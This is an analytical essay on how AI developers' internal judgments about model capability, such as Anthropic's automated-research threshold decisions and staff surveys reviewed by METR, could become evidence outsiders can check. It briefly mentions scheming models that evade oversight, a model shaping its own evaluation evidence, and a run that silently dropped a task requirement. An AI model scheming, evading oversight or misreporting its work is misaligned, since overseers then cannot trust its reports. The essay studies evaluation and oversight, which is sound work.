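# Turning AI developers' private judgments about their models into evidence outsiders can assess

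## What insiders know about their models and why outsiders cannot check it

Developers of the most capable AI models publish system cards, which report the tests and safety findings for a new model, and risk reports, which set out the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. Some conclusions in these documents rest on tests that another laboratory could repeat. Others rest on what insiders, the developer's own staff, have come to believe after weeks or months of working with a model, often before its release. Outsiders, including regulators, rivals, customers, researchers and the public, must judge the developer's claims without that experience. They can read an insider's conclusion but can seldom examine the experiences, observations and comparisons that led to it.

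### One officer's judgment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released on April 7, contains a clear example. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic had to determine whether the new model had crossed a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates itself, and it wants the threshold to apply early in such a loop.

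Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. By then, staff had had access to an early version for six weeks. The main reason for the conclusion was that they had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination after specialists write up their findings. The officer drew on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. Anthropic considered the judgment informed but conceded that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

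The other half of the finding also relies on this kind of perception. A model might speed up research dramatically through a narrow but extreme skill, even if it couldn't replace anyone. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because it expected people working with the model to readily notice such a skill.

Anthropic made the same argument three months later, in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It again named extensive day-to-day use as the most significant factor, "as with prior models". The company reached the same verdict in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called the model far from substituting for them.

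By November, Anthropic's estimate was close to the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic estimated its progress at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the estimate came out at two or more. Anthropic still judged that this model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thinks most of the company's decisions of this kind are good, but he calls them "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He reports that a day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models, not anything it had observed in current ones.

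All of these cards come from one developer, so they cannot settle how far other companies lean on the same sort of judgment.

### Why tests no longer settle the question

In earlier cards, Anthropic could cite firmer evidence from a set of automated research tasks, which it gave to each model as what it calls rule-out evaluations. A model that failed the tasks lacked abilities it would need to speed up research substantially. Success was much less informative because the tasks cover only well-defined pieces of a researcher's job. Once Mythos Preview and its immediate predecessors had exceeded the top human scores on nearly all of the tasks, the set no longer helped determine whether a model could substantially speed up research.

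A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows whether they are below a danger threshold. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic defines the term a little more narrowly, as the best models reaching or nearly reaching the maximum score. That definition leaves out some of the research tasks, which have no maximum score (a program can always run faster) but are still saturated in the broader sense. Tests can also saturate quickly. In April, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. By July, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark as saturated.

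Developers do write harder tests, but they cannot easily avoid a selection effect. To score a task automatically, someone has to define it tightly and specify what a correct answer looks like, and current models are strongest at tasks of that kind. The weaknesses that Anthropic's staff report are in managing a vague assignment over a week, knowing which result matters, and checking a claim before asserting it. A test that measured these well would need long runs and human graders, who would again be relying on judgment.

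Trends in benchmark results offer a partial way around this problem. Anthropic combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index and checks whether the index is rising faster than before. With Mythos Preview, the slope increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for a model that capable, so its score had a wide margin of error. The slope also doesn't show what caused the acceleration, and the threshold depends on the cause. To identify the cause, Anthropic had to rely on what its own staff knew. Anthropic acknowledged in the April card that its capability assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgments.

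### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, named this kind of knowledge "tacit". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example is that a person can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied the idea in laboratories by following scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser whose design was already in print. Nobody he studied got one working from written sources alone. The ones who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even a willing and successful builder could not always pass on the skill.

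Collins later found the same thing when he studied a measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) concerns physicists in Moscow who reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time once struck, a property that interested builders of gravitational-wave detectors. No Western group could reproduce their figures for about twenty years, until a group in Glasgow did so after working side by side with the Russians. Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned was the sort of detail that methods sections leave out, such as how one visitor greased the fine thread that held the crystal by drawing it across his own skin.

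Collins gave several reasons why knowledge like this fails to reach a reader. Scientists conceal some of it, and they leave some out because they do not realise that the reader needs it. They can demonstrate some of it but hardly describe it, and they use some without knowing that it matters.

The comparison with AI developers holds only partly, because Collins could tell who had acquired the skill by whether their laser worked. No such check exists, at the moment of decision, for the belief that a model is nowhere near replacing a senior researcher. That belief is a tacit judgment, meaning that it comes from experience and its holder cannot fully state the reasons for it. Tacit judgments can be wrong. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, several specific claims circulated among Anthropic's staff that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Follow-up showed that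 the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic admits that its follow-up was biased towards checking claims in the model's favour, so staff who underrated the model would have been less likely to be corrected.

### What the grounds consist of

Most of what insiders know about their models comes from ordinary use. They try to give the model parts of their work, day after day, and learn which parts it does well enough to use. Over many sessions they also get a sense of how often it fails, which they couldn't get from a single session.

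Insiders also remember failures and what happened afterward. Anthropic published a few excerpts from failed sessions to convey the officer's intuition, but much of the support for that intuition is not in the excerpts. The company says that these failures recur, that several full-time employees have worked on them for months, and that better prompting would not generally fix them. A reader can see one mistake in an excerpt but cannot check these claims from it.

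Insiders can compare a model with its predecessors on work that no benchmark covers. Anthropic's Opus 5 card describes a test in which the company gave Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 the same protein-design campaign. Each run had 24 hours and $10,000 to deliver 30 designs for proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and audited. One Opus 5 run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the selectivity requirement. The other delivered nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. The two models had scored about the same on the automated biology tests. Anthropic more or less acknowledges that three runs are a very small experiment, but they contributed to its conclusion that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing novel weapons.

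Insiders also base some of their judgments on second-hand information. The Responsible Scaling Officer cannot watch every team and so relies on what colleagues say in conversation and in small staff surveys.

Lastly, insiders know how the developer made the model. When the capability index bent upward with Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic therefore attributed the bend to human research rather than the feedback loop it was watching for.

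### Two obstacles that look alike from outside

The interviews about training differ from the other grounds in that the researchers could write down what the advances were, but Anthropic will not publish the details because they are research-sensitive. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. In July it also published only limited information about its internal measures of research acceleration, for competitive reasons.

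The grounds for a developer's judgment stay inside the company for two reasons, which call for different remedies. If the grounds are confidential, a trusted outsider can read them in an afternoon under a non-disclosure agreement. That outsider gains little if nobody can put the grounds into words. In that case, the laboratories Collins studied suggest a slower remedy, which is to spend time with the people and the work until one can judge for oneself.

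Outsiders will find it hard to tell these two obstacles apart, or to tell either from a case in which the developer has no good grounds for its judgment. A company that concludes its model has not crossed a threshold avoids whatever crossing it would require. A sincere officer with rich experience could publish the same paragraph as one who has talked himself into a convenient answer.

### Taking someone's word and looking for oneself

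An outsider who accepts an insider's judgment about a model without inspecting the grounds for it is relying on testimony. That can be reasonable, but the outsider needs some reason to think the insider is competent, candid, and not too strongly influenced by the employer's interests. Inspecting the grounds lets the outsider worry less about the insider's character, but it requires access and enough skill to interpret what one finds.

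From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But access to the internal evidence led METR to think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a different view from the one Anthropic had published in its August 2026 risk report.

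Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the resulting caveat that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, in comments reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since a faster race would worsen the risk METR was studying.

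The public did gain testimony from people who have seen the evidence and do not sell the models. But it still has to take their word for it, and the evidence is hard to interpret even for those who have seen it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Four procedures can make a developer's claims about its models easier for outsiders to assess. In structured surveys and forecasts, insiders answer fixed questions by stating their beliefs as numbers, which outsiders can compare and, for forecasts, score later. Sampled transcripts are records of real internal sessions with a model, selected at random and shared with outsiders after the developer redacts what it must keep secret. In a pre-registered evaluation, the developer commits to a test's design, analysis and decision rule before anyone knows the result. An embedded auditor works inside the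 developer for a sustained period, with access to staff, systems and records, and then signs a statement of what the evidence supports.

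## Stating the judgment as a claim and working out what a disclosure is worth

All four procedures need a definite statement to test, and insiders seldom state their judgments that precisely. When Anthropic's officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, the published sentence left open which version of the model the officer meant, what tools it had, and what would count as close. Someone has to settle these points before gathering evidence. The insider who holds the judgment is best placed to do so, ideally with a colleague who doubts the judgment.

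### From a judgment to a claim

1. Write the judgment as a sentence that could turn out to be false. Sweeping sentences are hard to defend. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a developer may be more confident that the chance of a stated loss is below a stated percentage than that there is no risk at all. For a model used only inside the company, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a comparative claim: internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public.

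2. Fix the model version, the setting, the threshold and the date. The setting can change the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a test program 190-fold with standard tooling and 427-fold with experimental tooling. On the company's scale, the first result falls short of eight hours of human work and the second exceeds forty. Thresholds can be loose too. One of Anthropic's refers to giving weapons developers "significant help", and the company concedes that on a very literal reading many models already do.

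3. List the grounds, including any that point the other way. For each, record who observed it, how often, and on which version. The failures that Anthropic published in April came from several snapshots, or saved versions, of the model.

4. Say what observation would have changed the judgment. The answer is worth more if the insider writes it down before the decision, because afterwards people can make almost any result fit.

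5. Assign each ground to a procedure that could carry it. Surveys suit impressions spread across many staff, and sampled transcripts suit things that happen in ordinary sessions. If a task can isolate an ability, the developer can register a test of it in advance. Confidential facts need an auditor. Some grounds will fit none of these, and the developer should label them as testimony.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

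Engineers in other hazardous industries lay out their reasoning in a similar way, in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to extend the practice to advanced AI, held that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

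A common notation distinguishes claims (statements about the world), evidence (data) and arguments (the inferences connecting them). An author can break a claim into sub-claims or replace it with a similar one that is easier to check. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer who claims that it would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. Three sub-claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. All three could be true and the original claim still false if there were delays between the stages, so the developer also needs a side-claim that each stage follows the last without delay. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), say authors should state such conditions explicitly so that doubts are easier to see.

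The notation also has a place for doubts, known as defeaters. A defeater can be evidence that the claim is false, a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, or a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. Outside reviewers raised a doubt of the third kind about a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities, but the evidence came from its behaviour in specific tasks. The reviewers also found the top-level claim under-specified.

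Feakins and colleagues fault an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. Anthropic's April reasoning has much the same gap between the evidence from daily use and the verdict. Their larger complaint is that AI developers write safety cases to justify a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of its safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. Someone who only wants one judgment checked can still use safety-case notation without answering that question.

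### One judgment as four claims

The claims below restate the April judgment. They concern the version of Mythos Preview in use at Anthropic on April 7, 2026, with the company's standard internal tools. The numbers are illustrative, and the officer would have to supply real ones.

| Claim | What would prove it false | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Given 20 loosely specified research assignments that each took a researcher about a week, the model completes at most 4 to a research manager's satisfaction, with nobody correcting it. | It completes 5 or more. | Pre-registered evaluation |
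| 2. In at least a third of March's research sessions of more than 20 turns, the user had to correct a factual error by the model. | A random sample shows a clearly lower share. | Sampled transcripts |
| 3. Before April 7, staff had spent at least two months trying to fix such errors in this model and its predecessors, and had not halved their frequency. | Internal records show less effort, or a fix that worked. | Embedded auditor |
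| 4. On July 7, after three more months of work on its tools, the same model will complete at most 10 of the 20 assignments. | It completes 11 or more in a repeat of the test. | Staff forecast |

The second claim generalises from one of the excerpts Anthropic published. In it, a model was writing a technical tutorial, and the user caught four factual errors over 38 turns. The user asked twice for a fact-check and still found errors afterwards.

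The judgment that a model is "not close to replacing researchers" combines two assertions, that the model lacks something the job requires and that it will not acquire it soon. Either claim 1 or claim 2 would establish the first assertion, given the further claim that nobody with that weakness could do the job. Claim 4 states the second assertion, and claim 3 is a reason to believe it. None of the four claims covers the other half of Anthropic's threshold, a dramatic speed-up that replaces nobody, which would need its own claims.

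This structure affects how confident the officer can be overall. Suppose the officer is 90% sure of each claim and the claims are independent. If the conclusion required all four, confidence in it would be only 66%. Because it requires claim 4 and either claim 1 or claim 2, confidence is 89%, before allowing for doubts about the side-claim. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment with seven components that all had to hold, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. The numbers are more useful for comparing arguments than for measuring how safe a model is.

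### How far a report should move an outsider

If the developer now publishes a reassuring report, an outsider should ask how likely that report was to appear even if the model were over the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a tool that judges whether software has passed its tests. Engineers have checked the tool thoroughly, but only against the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed, those checks are not evidence that the tool can judge the changed parts. Similarly, insiders' experience with an early snapshot of a model may not be evidence about what has changed since.

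The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the report if the worrying hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after reading the report:

$$\frac{P(\text{over} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{under} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{over})}{P(\text{under})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{over})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{under})}$$

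Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over it and 900 under. If 99% of the models under the threshold get a reassuring report, that makes 891 reports. If 60% of the models over the threshold also get one, that adds 60 more, and the chance that a model with a reassuring report is over the threshold is 60 in 951, or about 6.3%. If only 10% of them get one, the chance is 10 in 901, or about 1.1%. The likelihood ratios in the two cases are about 0.61 and 0.10.

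The report could be worded identically in both cases. The cases differ in how the developer would have behaved with a more dangerous model, which an outsider can only estimate. The 60% might arise because staff would miss the danger in 20% of cases and the company would publish the same reassurance in half of the remaining 80%. If the company always reported the dangers its staff noticed, the figure would fall only to 20%, for a posterior of about 2.2%. Reducing it further would require better ways of noticing danger. The four procedures are worthwhile to the extent that they make a reassuring result hard to obtain for a model over the threshold.

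### Why reassurance tends to appear either way

Under the 60% assumption, 40 of the 100 models over the threshold would produce no reassuring report, compared with 9 of the 900 under it, so an outsider who saw no report should put the chance of danger at about 82%. A developer that understands this has a strong motive to publish something reassuring whatever it has found. If a report would appear 99% of the time whether the model was over or under the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the report should leave the outsider's estimate at 10%.

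Selective publication can make a disclosure similarly misleading even when every published statement is true. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time for a model under the threshold and 20% of the time for one over it. A reassuring result from a single test chosen in advance would lower the probability that the model is over the threshold from 10% to about 2.4%. If the developer instead runs five independent tests of this quality and publishes only the best result, at least one will be reassuring in 67% of cases where the model is over the threshold, and almost always where it is under. A reassuring result then lowers the probability only to about 7%, but an outsider who doesn't know about the other four tests will still put it at 2.4%.

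Incentives can also distort the evidence before anyone chooses what to publish. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks the effect is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if they couldn't make the case. He would rather have developers compile the strongest evidence both for and against risk, including incidents and interviews with staff, and have outsiders without conflicts of interest review it. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proving safety, but expects a demand for safety cases to produce bad ones. Joshua Clymer, who has worked on AI safety cases, is more positive about writing them. He is quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* as expecting most of the value to come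 from clearer thinking among researchers. The two views are compatible if researchers write down the best case against their claim as well as the case for it.

The model can also influence which evidence is selected. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise the failures it published in April, though people vetted the results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns of material optimised "to be accepted rather than understood". It recommends that when a system can take part in its own assessment, the safety case should address how far the system's outputs count as evidence.

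### Costly signals and admissions against interest

Some disclosures are harder to fake because they are costly signals, meaning actions that would burden the developer much more if its claim were false than if it were true. For example, a developer that gives an outside body the power to delay a release risks little if it expects to pass the review and a great deal if it expects to fail. An action that would burden the developer equally in both cases gives outsiders no evidence for the claim, however large the burden.

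In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold. A developer that cared little about the risks would be less likely to accept the delay, so the pause is some evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Outsiders cannot tell how strong that evidence is because they don't know how much the pause set OpenAI back, as it used the time to strengthen its safeguards and continued smaller training runs. The pause is also poor evidence that the models are safe, since OpenAI paused to bring its safeguards up to its own standards.

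An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker if people believe it. Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own work, so they would seldom make such a statement if it were false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. Both disclosures are good evidence that the developers' tests had gaps.

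Other admissions hurt the developer less than they seem to. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company gave up sales, but it also told customers and investors that it had an exceptionally powerful model, which it offered to selected partners. A developer might want to send that message even if the danger were modest. OpenAI's account of its missed failures also describes new evaluations, better monitoring and a return to limited use, so a reader may come away more confident in the company than before. An admission does even less harm to the developer if the facts were about to come out anyway, or if it is so general that any developer could make it. Anthropic's remark that it is not confident it has found every problem is candid, but it would be true whether or not the company was careful.

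## Surveying staff about what a model can do

A developer can turn the impressions of many insiders into counts by asking them all the same question. Anthropic listed a survey of internal use among its autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and again for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. In February 2026, Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on the survey answers of 16 members of its technical staff, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests.

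The threshold in force that month was lower than the one Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview in April. A model crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher (L4 at Anthropic). Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and instructions). Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five to clarify their views, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

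For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review covers the February risk report and predates the autumn review described earlier. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish that. Its criticisms cover nearly every stage of designing a survey.

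### Who answers

Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on power users. For Opus 4.6 the company also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because power users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, which would skew the results. But Anthropic also recognised that people who seldom use a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it. The choice of respondents affects the results. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and Anthropic noted that these estimates were lower than those from its surveys of power users.

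A developer can avoid the dilemma by surveying both groups and reporting their answers separately, along with how many weeks each person has used this version of the model and what they used it for. METR asked Anthropic to describe participants' access better in future. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the limits of capability elicitation, meaning how much more the model might do with better tools and prompts.

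Respondents also compared the model with an L4 in their own domain, so the five and the eleven may not have disagreed. A model could be ready to replace a junior engineer on one team and useless on another. Anthropic set no cut-off in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all internal domains. Sixteen people are too few to show such a pattern, because many domains would have only one or two respondents. To look for it, a developer would need several people from each domain, drawn at random from everyone who has used the model enough to have a view.

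### What they are asked

The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for the safety level linked to the threshold. At the top, staff read in bold that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the purpose, but thought it plausible that the title and opening made people somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the level out.

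The heading above the key question is harder to defend. In it, Anthropic said it wanted to understand which capabilities of a drop-in L4 "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to reject the heading's premise before answering. METR classed all this as a minor issue and recommended neutral wording.

Another problem was that Anthropic's risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements staff had considered. Someone who thought ambitious new tooling would turn the model into an L4 could have truthfully answered "unlikely" on the form and still disagreed with the published sentence. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word. Readers can catch such differences if the developer prints the exact questions next to the results.

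The definitions in a survey question need as much care as its tone. Anthropic talked to the five outliers and found that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold. Some of the eleven may have had a harder one in mind. A better question might read: "Consider the version of the model in use today. What is the probability that, by May 1 and with modest improvements to your team's current tools, it could do all the work of an L4 on your team, with no more supervision than an L4 gets?" The form could also explain how to treat a few borderline cases, such as a model that someone has to restart every morning.

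### The answer scale

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody considered replacement likely. METR rated this a significant issue because the answers to that question alone were compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%.

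METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. If people enter their own percentages, the developer can publish the whole spread of answers, and outsiders can later score them against what happened (see the next section). But entering a percentage does not make people better at telling a 1% chance from a 5% one.

### Anonymity and follow-up

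Anthropic contacted the five outliers by direct message, so it knew who had given which answer. Knowing the names lets a developer clear up misunderstandings, but it may also affect what people are willing to write, because their employer can see who dissents. As a compromise, someone outside the company could hold the names, pass questions to respondents and return the replies without attribution. They would also have to remove details such as job titles, which may be enough to identify someone in a small team.

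Anthropic had a good reason to ask for clarification, because several of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile. Some thought the model could replace an L4 but was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it barely improved their own productivity. After the conversations, Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

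METR objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue. METR had no reason to expect, from what Anthropic shared, that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries.

Following up only on positive answers can make a survey undercount the staff who believe a model is capable. Suppose 30 of 100 staff believe a model could replace an L4, and one in ten people on each side misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The form then shows 34 positive answers, of which 27 are genuine and 7 are mistakes. If the company checks only those 34, it corrects the 7 mistakes and reports 27, missing the 3 believers who ticked "unlikely". That error is small. But if a third of the 27 also soften their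 answers because a message from a colleague feels like a challenge, the company reports 18 and misses 12 of the 30 dissenting staff.

The developer can reduce both effects by deciding before the survey which combinations of answers will trigger a follow-up, and by applying that rule whichever conclusion the answers support. It should also contact some respondents whose answers look unremarkable. Respondents who change an answer should do so in writing and give a reason, and the developer should keep the original answer.

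### What the company publishes

One of the five did not directly answer the question when Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not believe the threshold was met. Anthropic therefore stated that none of the participants believed the threshold was met, which METR considered inaccurate. After follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR wrote its published review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the statement.

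To its credit, Anthropic printed the initial counts of 11, 3 and 2 in the system card's detailed account of the survey. But the card's summary of conclusions gave only the final count of zero, so anyone who read only the summary would not have learned that 5 of the 16 respondents (31%) first answered otherwise. A company should report the initial and final counts in the same sentence, along with how many people it invited and how many never replied.

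### What sixteen answers can establish

Even taken at face value, a count of 0 of 16 does not rule out a sizeable minority elsewhere in the company who think the model could meet the threshold. If a share $p$ of comparable staff think so, the chance that 16 people drawn at random include none of them is $(1-p)^{16}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 17%, so a larger minority would probably have shown up in the sample. Statisticians call 17% the 95% upper bound. The table gives the same bound for other results.

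| Positive answers | Share of sample | 95% upper bound among comparable staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 of 16 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 of 16 | 31% | 55% |
| 0 of 59 | 0% | 5% |
| 0 of 130 | 0% | 2.3% |

If the person who never directly answered thought the threshold was met, the bound rises from 17% to 26%. With the initial answers, before follow-up, it is 55%, so those answers could not rule out that a majority thought the threshold was met. These figures assume a random sample, which Anthropic did not draw, so the real uncertainty is larger.

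The 17% is an upper bound on the share of researchers who might hold the view, not the probability that the view is right. If Anthropic had asked every researcher it employs and none had held the view, the bound would be zero, but all of them could still have been wrong about what three months of better tooling would do. Colleagues are likely to share mistakes because they use the same tools and hear the same stories about the model.

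The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose that 2% of staff would say a model is over the threshold when it is not. If it is over, suppose there is a 50% chance that 30% of staff notice and say so, and a 50% chance that nearly everyone shares a blind spot and only 2% say so. The probability that none of 16 respondents raises a concern is then about 36% if the model is over the threshold and 72% if it is under, for a ratio of 0.50. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was over the threshold should lower that to about 5%. Surveying 160 people and again finding no concern would leave the ratio at 0.50, because a larger sample does not remove a shared blind spot. Without the possibility of a blind spot, the ratio for 16 people would be below 0.005.

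METR's conclusion is consistent with this arithmetic. METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of evidence from outside the company, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research in any dangerous field.

### What Anthropic did with later models

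In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it published the raw counts without holding one.

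The initial answers were similar for the two models, with 5 of 16 people (31%) believing for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. Nearly all of the apparent increase in the headline results, from no believers to five, comes from dropping the follow-up. The questions may also have differed slightly, since the first survey asked about a chance above 50%. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model on Anthropic's tests, but the difference did not show up in surveys this small.

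Anthropic released fuller results from an extended survey about Mythos Preview in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, remarks on an extreme gap between the answers "already here" and "likely within 3 months". If better scaffolding can turn a model into a replacement within three months, a developer could cross a threshold without training a new model, and the survey in its system card, taken at release, would be out of date.

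In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so the earlier finding covered it. In June, Claude Mythos 5 did advance beyond Mythos Preview, and Anthropic assessed it afresh without reporting a staff survey. Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use of the model, supported by examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 internal uses. Its internal measures of research acceleration, most unpublished, included direct estimates of productivity.

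The examples from June are more informative about what goes wrong than a survey's list of weaknesses, but they do not show whether anyone at Anthropic thought the model was over the threshold. An outsider could see in February and April that some people did.

### How well people judge their own productivity

Surveys that ask whether a model could replace staff don't detect a dramatic speed-up that replaces nobody. METR gives the example of an AI that does all the engineering and runs and analyses every experiment while people choose the overall direction. Developers therefore also ask staff how much more productive a model makes them.

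Anthropic reported such a result for Mythos Preview. Staff estimated their productivity relative to having no AI, and the geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme answers, was about four times. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic took the figure seriously but estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger. Readers therefore have to accept Anthropic's conversion between productivity and progress to compare the fourfold figure with a threshold of doubled progress.

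It is also unclear what people mean by "productivity". METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but on three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

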